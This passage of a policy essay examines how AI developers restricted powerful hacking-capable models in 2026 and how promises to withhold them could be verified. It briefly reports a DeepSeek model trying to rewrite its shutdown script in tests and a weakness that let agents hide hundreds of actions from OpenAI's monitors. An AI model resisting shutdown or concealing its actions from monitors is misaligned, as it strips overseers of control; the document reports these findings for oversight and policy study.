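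| Child abuse images, 2024 | Clear on the images, looser on safeguards | Rarely, except on public model-sharing sites | Mostly staff and testing | Companies outside the group, and models people already have |
| Election fakes, 2024 | Vague | Hardly ever | Low | Companies outside the accord, and open-weight models |
| Police facial recognition, 2020 | Fairly clear but narrow | Sometimes, through public contracts | Low at the time | Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and others |
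| Dangerous DNA, since 2009 | Fairly clear, with expert judgement | Rarely, without test orders | Continuing, and larger relative to price as DNA gets cheaper | About a fifth of capacity, by the industry's estimate |

A clear limit makes a pledge easier to judge, as the difference between the robot letter and the Munich accord shows, but it doesn't make the pledge effective. The robot makers wrote the clearest ban, and armies still acquired armed robots. DNA screening has probably done more to obstruct misuse, even though its rules need expert judgement, because the member companies check each order before delivering it.

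Several of these limits may have lasted because they lost the companies little money. IBM and Microsoft gave up little business, and an AI company makes no legitimate money from abuse images. Boston Dynamics did turn down revenue, but it could still sell unarmed robots to everyone else. None of these companies had to withhold its best-selling product while a close rival sold an equivalent, as a non-proliferation agreement might require of a frontier developer.

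Five cases can't establish how much each factor matters. Even if each factor in the table could only be high or low, there would be 16 combinations, more than five cases can cover. All five pledges also left some suppliers out, so none shows what happens when a pledge covers the whole market. The explanation that outsiders weakened these pledges is based on what buyers did, such as the police departments that kept using NEC or Clearview, rather than on a statistical pattern.

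The outcomes were also measured differently. Reporters filmed armed robots, Thorn relied on what companies told it, and nobody knows how many dangerous DNA orders went to suppliers that don't screen. The cases are also among the best known, and companies may have quietly abandoned other pledges that nobody followed up. These cases can help find weak points in a proposed agreement, such as a promise to check customers only "when possible", but they don't show how likely the agreement is to hold.

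## What have AI companies withheld without an agreement?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions over the next nine months, and two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model before OpenAI did.

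In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese companies each withheld something far more powerful, without having promised the others they would. Firms that restrain themselves may not need an agreement, but most of these restrictions are only a few months old, and each company can lift its own at any time.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source programs, and to stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay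 $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

A small group like this can protect many people outside it, because a repair to widely used software reaches everyone who installs the update. Mythos Preview found a way to take complete control of a machine by combining several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have fixed both problems. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it had found without helping anyone exploit the flaw.

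Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it wanted to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Organisations outside the first group spent two months lobbying for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

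Anthropic still decided who could join the programme. It declined to name the new participants, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had left out anyone with a better claim to join. Anthropic had itself suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be better placed to run such work. The programme has also drawn objections under competition law.

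By June OpenAI had a comparable model, and Anthropic wrote that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking abilities were "around the corner". Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. That month Anthropic widened access to a newer model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of credits, set up the same month, for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Project Glasswing's members into one of them.

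In six months, Anthropic's programme went from serving about 50 chosen organisations to accepting applications. Anthropic might have widened it anyway, since it had always meant to. But once anyone could download GLM-5.3, refusing an honest security firm access to Mythos Preview would mostly have harmed that firm. Restricting Anthropic's newer models can still gain time, but only where those models are better than GLM-5.3.

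Software makers also have to keep up with the repairs. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop in June, warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm companies in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could patch them. Defenders without access to Mythos could still use weaker tools, such as Claude Security, an Anthropic product based on its public Opus 4.8 model. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

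### OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders

OpenAI instead limited what its model would help ordinary customers do. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, although the model had come close to Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a company network. It then relaxed the limits for defenders who passed its checks, under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 7 May it added a special version of the model, as announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

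OpenAI offers three levels of access to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The public gets the model with its standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with looser filters, so that a researcher can, for example, reproduce a known flaw to repair it. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is meant for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI trained this version to refuse less often and monitors its users more closely.

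Anyone who broke into a vetted user's account would also get past the filters. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use the most permissive models therefore have to turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead confirm that their staff use phishing-resistant logins.

An attacker outside Project Glasswing could not send Mythos Preview a request unless a participant let them in. With GPT-5.5, an attacker could buy an account and try to get past the filters. OpenAI's approach therefore excludes fewer honest customers, but it depends much more on how well the filters work.

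Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement in June, when it launched Fable 5 to the public and planned to offer the less restricted Mythos 5 only to approved users. Its head of product for research told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work. The two companies ended up with much the same system, apparently without an agreement.

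### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

Because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, they can widen access and later narrow it. DeepSeek usually publishes its weights, so it must decide before release whether to restrict a model. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a risk policy that could stop people from downloading some of its future models. It has not announced that it will withhold the weights of any particular model (Exame, 2026).

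Under the policy, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. It assesses four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of human control. In each area, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns a level. The table draws on accounts in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

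| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but weaker than the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to DeepSeek's "red lines", steps to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
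| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | An analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the same committee |

DeepSeek bases its conditions for releasing model weights on a model's capabilities in each risk area rather than on an overall score, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre at most things but matches the best closed models in biology would therefore face the strictest conditions. If DeepSeek finds the risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, release a different version instead or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

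DeepSeek will also turn off its online service's filters when it tests any model it might publish. Those filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights don't get them. In tests by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with filters on and 40% of the time without them, ChinaTechNews reported. But people who download a model can also retrain it, so a test that only removes the filters may still underestimate the danger.

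The policy's main weakness is that DeepSeek judges its own safety margin. The policy relies on experts' judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The ethics committee must have at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts only when DeepSeek thinks they are needed. DeepSeek does keep the staff who test models separate from those who release them, and it promises to state with each release which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. Outsiders should therefore learn its reasons, but they may not learn enough to judge them.

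A model's level can also fall without any change in the model. Suppose the strongest open-weight model succeeds in 12% of attempts on a hacking test and the strongest closed model succeeds in 40%. A new DeepSeek model that succeeds in 25% is at L2, so it needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that scores 30%, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment. A model that scores 45% starts at L3 but falls to L2 once a closed model scores 60%.

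DeepSeek's levels therefore restrict whatever is most advanced at the time, rather than a fixed capability. If the policy had been in force in August, a DeepSeek model as good as GLM-5.3 would probably have been at L2, since the best closed models were some months ahead. The red lines could set a fixed limit, because a model that helps somebody make a pathogen is dangerous however many similar models exist. But DeepSeek requires an analysis of the red lines only from L2 upwards.

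Still, this is much more than DeepSeek had offered before. It released an earlier model, V3.2, without saying whether it had tested it for safety, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Other Chinese companies have rarely published safety test results either. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers.

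### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Three other Chinese companies had already changed how they released models that autumn. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent published the weights of Hy4, and Moonshot those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but both companies first reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become advanced enough to do real harm.

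Alibaba still releases some models with open weights. On 4 December, TechNode listed a new open Qwen model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, among its latest stories. Keeping the best model private while giving away smaller ones also makes commercial sense, because customers who want the best model have to pay Alibaba for it. The company may have withheld its flagship for safety, commercial reasons or both.

Tencent and Moonshot chose a compromise that does them less harm. Their customers can still download a model for programming or office work, and only those who wanted help with hacking lose much. Some of these customers are defenders, however, and a model that is worse at building attacks may also be worse at checking whether a flaw is serious. Ding and Anderson also report that the new models have better defensive abilities.

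### Do such reductions survive retraining?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether retraining can restore the hacking abilities of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, but that no existing method removes the risk completely.

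Earlier experiments suggest that how a developer removes dangerous knowledge matters a great deal. Training a finished model to "unlearn" it often hides the knowledge instead of deleting it. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere took models that had gone through one leading unlearning method and trained them on ten unrelated examples, after which the models recovered most of their hazardous abilities.

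Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data works better than adding protections afterwards. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and AISI filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the data for a fairly small model. The model resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, over ten times better than models with protections added later. But it could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in a prompt, as an attacker with a search engine could.

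Filtering probably wouldn't work as well for hacking. Virology is a specialised subject that a programming assistant can do without, but finding a flaw in software requires many of the same skills as writing software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to its strength in programming and reasoning. A developer who removed every text about cyberattacks would leave those skills in place, and somebody with enough computing power could build on them with further training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2. Few criminals have Z.ai's resources, so filtering might still stop many of them, even if a state could undo its effects.

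A good test would be to give a skilled team a copy of Hy4 and a fixed budget, say $10,000, and measure how much of the model's hacking ability they could restore. If they could restore nearly all of it for $10,000, Tencent would have gained very little by removing it. If they needed $10 million, the reduction would be a serious obstacle to everyone except governments and large companies. Tencent could run this test before release, when it could still act on the result.

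### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The companies acted without an agreement, but their governments were putting pressure on them. On 2 June 2026, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The order set up a voluntary 30-day cyber review of models before release (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). It also directed federal agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

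Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a binding order for Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such an order can cover a company's own staff as well as its customers abroad. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, though some have since become citizens.

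Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The government soon reversed its decision on Fable 5, and Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic would bring back Mythos 5 as well. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips, and that the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

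They think the order damaged trust in American AI. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which it advertised as a model that companies anywhere could download and run on their own hardware. Z.ai had already trained the model before the order, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. But the episode gave foreign customers a good reason to want a copy that nobody else could switch off, and a limit that drives them to unmonitored models could make misuse harder to detect.

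China already required a security assessment before a company offered a model to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had completed it by the end of 2025. But the rules mostly covered online services inside China, so companies had more freedom to publish weights on foreign websites. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson reported that models officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad.

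This gives Chinese companies a commercial reason to weaken their models' hacking abilities. If Tencent wants people abroad to use Hy4, its safest course is to make sure no official could mistake the model for a weapon. Ding and Anderson describe the releases by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as following the draft, but that doesn't prove the draft caused them. CrowdStrike's report that hackers had used DeepSeek in attacks on 14 countries may also have influenced the companies.

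Unlike non-proliferation, export controls leave the capability available to people at home. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees models with strong hacking abilities as strategic assets. An export ban could keep such a model from criminals abroad while leaving it available to China's state-linked hackers. The American order likewise did nothing to prevent misuse by Americans.

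Beijing still wants Chinese companies to share their models. In July, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" (Webster, 2026). The draft may therefore end up restricting only a few models, or officials may quietly decide case by case.

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing earlier in 2026 to set up further talks between their governments on AI. American media reported that the topics planned for the summit included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are a promising place to start, because researchers in each country can download and test the other's models without trusting anyone. They propose a technical working group that could move on to shared standards and perhaps red lines. They also warn that either side might be tempted to use safety standards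 against the other's products.

Such talks could cover the Chinese developers that a purely American agreement would miss, but the companies may not want to wait for the talks. A working group could easily take a year to agree on a single test, while open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in about four months.

### Does this make an agreement unnecessary?

By December 2026, leading developers in both countries had set some limits on their own. Each could choose rules that suited its business without negotiating with a competitor. Their choices can also reinforce one another. For example, if Alibaba and Moonshot publish only weaker models, the strongest open-weight model will improve more slowly, so DeepSeek's next model is more likely to reach L2 or L3 and face stricter conditions.

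But the effect also works in reverse, since one ambitious release by Z.ai could move several DeepSeek models down a level. The companies have withheld different things. Anthropic limits who may use its least restricted models, Alibaba has withheld the weights of one flagship, and Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their models' hacking ability but may not have done the same for biology. An attacker can look for a combination of model and ability that no company has restricted.

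The companies can also change their minds quickly and without anyone's permission, as DeepSeek did. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that even the strongest models would be open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. Five months later the company gave itself the option of keeping its strongest models closed. That was probably the right decision, but DeepSeek could reverse it just as fast. Tencent and Moonshot may likewise lose interest in weakening their models if the Ministry of Commerce drops its draft.

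These policies are also too new to have been tested much. Anthropic turned away customers for Mythos Preview, but it may have lacked the chips to serve many more at the time. DeepSeek has not yet had to withhold a valuable model under its new rules while a rival published one almost as good. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will strictly keep self-imposed safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports that doubt.

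The convergence is therefore good evidence that firms are willing to hold back, but weak evidence that they will continue. It also makes an agreement easier to reach, since each company would mostly be promising to continue what it already does. The most useful thing an agreement could add might be a common test, so that other firms could interpret Tencent's "reduced" and DeepSeek's "L2".

A more modest agreement would require only notice and leave each company's policy alone. Each signatory would promise to tell the others, and a public body such as CAISI or AISI, 60 days before it loosened a restriction or published the weights of a model above an agreed score. DeepSeek could still publish an L3 model, but software makers would have two months to look for the flaws it could exploit. Companies might object that the warning would help competitors plan their own releases. They could reduce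 that problem by notifying only the public body, which could alert software makers without naming the model.

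## How could a firm's promise to hold back be checked?

If a company promises its competitors that it will keep a model's weights private, or give them 60 days' notice before publishing, they need evidence to judge whether it is keeping that promise. Gathering this evidence is called verification. Anyone can see when a company publishes weights, but outsiders may never know if it quietly gives them to one customer or trains a forbidden model in a data centre nobody else can enter.

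*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce a ban on certain AI research, which is a harder problem than checking a firm's promise. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what chips are being used for, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Firms can't use all of them, since Anthropic, for example, can't get a search warrant against OpenAI or tap its phones. But both could accept auditors, keep records for inspection, have staff sign statements and protect whistleblowers.

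### Not publishing weights

Suppose Google promises not to publish any model that scores above 10% on ExploitBench. If it broke that promise, the evidence would be a download page, which users and competitors would find within hours. They would find it before most of the harm occurred, but too late to prevent that harm.

Google could still get around the promise secretly by handing the weights to a partner, or by guarding them badly and blaming a thief when they appeared online. Investigators could identify the model by comparing the leaked weights with Google's own, but they would struggle to prove who leaked them.

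The firms might also argue about whether the published model was over the limit. This is much easier to settle for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone can test it without filters for as long as they like, and can retrain it first to see what it could be made to do. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test on identical files. Tencent says it reduced Hy4's hacking ability, and competitors could check this without its help. But to check before release, they would need Tencent to give the files to a tester.

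Test scores also have a margin of error. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%, but with that many attempts its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 15%. A developer accused of exceeding a 10% limit could therefore blame chance. The firms should agree in advance on the test, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a breach.

### Serving only vetted users

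A company that sells access already has the main evidence in its access logs, which record which account sent each request, when, to which model, and how much computing it used. An auditor would pick accounts at random from the approved list, read each customer's identity documents and the reasons for approval, and then contact the customer. The auditor would also compare the logs with billing and computing records, because a customer missing from the logs would still use computing chips. The auditor could also apply for access under a false identity, much as an inspector might place a test order with a DNA company.

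Random checks are good at finding careless vetting. If 1% of a company's 10,000 customer accounts were never vetted, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if the company has deliberately let in a single forbidden customer, the sample will include that customer only 3% of the time. In that case, the auditor needs a mismatch in the computing records or a tip from an employee.

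The company could alter its logs before the auditor arrives. If it sent the auditor a cryptographic hash of each day's log that evening, the auditor could detect any later change. Scher mentions a similar signed ledger for a company's software code. But a hash can't expose activity that the company never logged.

Competitors shouldn't audit each other, since they would learn who each other's customers are. Even a good auditor will usually find a breach only after the wrong customer has used the model, though perhaps before an attack. Resold accounts are another problem, because their paperwork is in order and only the pattern of use looks odd, for example when requests on one account come from 12 countries.

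AI companies keep such logs to catch misuse, but letting outsiders inspect them is still mostly a proposal. Many companies also run automated filters over what customers send. Scher expects that they could easily add another forbidden use to those filters, but would find it very difficult to prove to an inspector that the filters cover everything.

### Guarding weights against theft

Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so an outside auditor has to inspect it. The auditor can check which employees can copy the weights and whether an alarm goes off when someone moves a very large file off the system. The auditor can also hire hackers to attempt a break-in.

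Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research nonprofit, each sent one researcher to run a comparable exercise on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. An agreement on weight security would need testers to return and check such fixes.

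A theft is harder to detect than a security weakness, because the thief copies the files and leaves the originals in place. The firm may not notice, and if it does, it has reason to keep quiet. Other firms may learn of the theft only if the files appear online.

A theft of model weights doesn't prove that the firm was careless. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of weight security as medium on a three-level scale, meaning that it still needs significant effort. Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state. Firms would therefore do better to promise specific precautions, which an auditor can inspect, than to promise that their weights will never be stolen.

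### Testing before release

Developers usually publish a report called a system card with a new model. If a developer promises to test its models and then launches one without a report, the public can see the breach that day. But a developer can keep the promise with a poor test, or leave the worst results out of the report. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

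Outside evaluators can test the model too, if they get enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release and got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could at least disclose the shortfall, because the standard calls for evaluators to describe the conditions they worked under. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies what AI systems can do, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

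Of the five promises considered here, this one is the most likely to expose a danger before anyone is harmed. But finding the danger only helps if somebody can delay the launch. When evaluators run out of time, the company can usually release the model anyway.

Models can be tested before they are launched. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, not the risk of misuse by customers. Through regular tests of this kind, members of an agreement could also learn that one of them had reached a restricted capability in time to decide how to respond.

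### Not building a capability

A promise not to build something is a pacing promise. It is the hardest of the five to check because a company may be able to break it without involving anyone outside.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, so computing records are the obvious evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which governments would track chips from factory to data centre and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Inspectors at those sites would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal.

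Much of the technology needed to check such a promise is missing. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave a low rating to monitoring built into chips. In August 2026 *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still listed verification technology among the things the United States should develop quickly.

Small experiments are a deeper problem. Peter Barnett studied the computing used to develop new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques took less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total, according to Scher, who knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Eight H100s would have cost about $250,000 in 2025. The proposal above would allow twice that many chips outside monitored sites, and a training run would need approval only at ten times that amount of computation.

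This finding is about inventing techniques, not training a frontier model with them. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. Inspectors could therefore use computing records to catch a firm that trains a large forbidden model, but they probably wouldn't catch a firm that spends a year working out how to train one and waits for the agreement to expire.

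Computing records also don't show what a permitted run is for. A run meant to improve programming can improve hacking as well, so a firm could acquire the forbidden capability by accident and find out only when it tests the model.

### What employees can reveal

Employees know about secret sales and training runs that no log records, so they could sign statements that the company has kept its promise. Five or more employees from different divisions might do this every few months, for example. For a promise to serve only vetted users, the signatories might include somebody from sales, somebody from security and an engineer who runs the servers. Such statements are only a proposal for AI, but American law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher considers the statements cheap but useless against a really competent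 cheat.

A whistleblower channel lets an employee send evidence of a breach to an independent body. The body hides the employee's identity, checks the evidence against records it requests from the company, and tells the other members of the agreement if it confirms a breach. Barnett and colleagues rated whistleblower channels as highly ready because they need no new technology.

Employees are more likely to expose a violation when more of them know about it. Suppose each employee who knows about a forbidden sale has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64% if 50 employees know and 10% if five know. A large training run is hard to hide from colleagues, but two executives and an engineer could copy a set of weights for a customer.

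Money and fear both affect the 2% chance in the example. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A voluntary agreement without fines would have no penalties to share, but its members could pay into a reward fund. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If the chance fell from 2% to 0.5%, even a secret known to 50 people would come out only 22% of the time.

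Companies can also report their own failures. An incident report describes what happened, which model was involved, who gained access and what the company has changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in 2026. Such reports come after the event and depend on the company noticing it, but they can help other members fix the same weakness before somebody exploits it.

| Method | What it is best at finding | Status in December 2026 |
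|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and audits | Dangerous abilities, weak security | In use, on terms each company negotiates |
| Embedded evaluators | Differences between stated and actual practice | Starting at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Access logs | Customers who were never vetted | Companies keep them; outside inspection is mostly proposed |
| Signed staff statements | Breaches that several managers would have to lie about | Proposed |
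| Whistleblower channels | Secrets known to many employees | In use, with some legal protection |
| Incident reports | Failures that the company has noticed | In use, and compulsory for some incidents |
| Computing records | Large training runs | Companies keep them; outside monitoring is proposed |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company embed outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

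Other industries already have inspectors working on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Amodei compared his idea to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that a company can take in evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. Other parts of Amodei's plan would require coordination, and he wanted waivers from competition law for those.

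The method suits a non-proliferation promise well. If a company has agreed to sell a model only to vetted users, an evaluator working in its offices could read the approval rules, sit in when staff discuss a difficult applicant, look at the server records for that customer and ask an engineer about anything that doesn't match the rules. A visiting tester with a copy of the model wouldn't see the rules, discussions or records.

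Anthropic was the first firm to act, announcing on 18 September that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead its embedded evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

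Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, but in November the company announced much narrower agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

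These are credible organisations with useful work to do, and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. But the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI is keeping its own safety commitments. A non-proliferation agreement would need that kind of check. The assessors also can't read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

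Under Apollo's terms for publishing its findings, OpenAI may black out confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a customer outside the agreed group had been using a restricted model. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo couldn't report it. It could still say that OpenAI had refused a confirmation and explain how that limited its conclusions, which would be useful to a competitor deciding whether to keep its own promise.

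### How much detection is enough?

Inspectors will miss some breaches, but a penalty can still deter cheating. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post submitted to the web forum LessWrong, gives a simple model of how likely punishment has to be for this to work. The forum's automated check rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text, so it has no standing as research, but anyone can check the algebra.

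*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* gives a company that has joined an agreement two options, with these payoffs:

Following the rules: V − C − p_honest × F

Secretly cheating: V + G − H − p_cheat × F

V is the value of membership, C the cost of following the rules, G the additional gain from secretly breaking them, and H the cost of hiding the violation. F is what a sanction costs the company, whether as a fine or through the loss of a licence or a market. p_cheat is the probability of a sanction if the company cheats, and p_honest is the probability that it suffers one by mistake while following the rules. V is the same in both lines, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other. Following the rules is better when

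(p_cheat − p_honest) × F > G + C − H.

Suppose, in millions of dollars, that G = 100, C = 20, H = 10 and F = 500. The right side is 110, so the gap between the two probabilities has to exceed 110/500, or 0.22. If inspectors wrongly punish 5% of honest companies, they have to punish more than 27% of companies that cheat. The 27% is a rate of punishment, so if only half of detected breaches lead to a sanction, inspectors have to detect more than 54% of all breaches.

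A bigger penalty lowers this requirement but can put companies off joining. An honest company joins only if V exceeds C + p_honest × F, which here is $20 million + $25 million, or $45 million. Doubling F to $1 billion halves the required gap to 0.11, but membership then has to be worth more than $70 million. Reducing wrongful sanctions is better for everybody. If they fall to 1% and F stays at $500 million, membership needs to be worth only $25 million, and inspectors have to punish just over 23% of cheats.

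The sanction needed to enforce a promise varies widely across the five. When a company publishes forbidden weights, everybody knows, so if the members always punish it and never punish anyone wrongly, a sanction of a little over $110 million is enough. If a secret sale has a 10% chance of leading to a sanction and an honest company has a 1% chance of being sanctioned, the sanction has to exceed $1.2 billion, which a group of firms without government backing would find very hard to impose. If the worst the group can do is expel a member, and expulsion costs that member $50 million, no amount of inspection will satisfy the condition.

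The model covers one company making one decision. It leaves out the possibility that a breach will lead others to cheat, and it assumes that the company weighs gains and losses by their expected value.

### Tests that miss an ability

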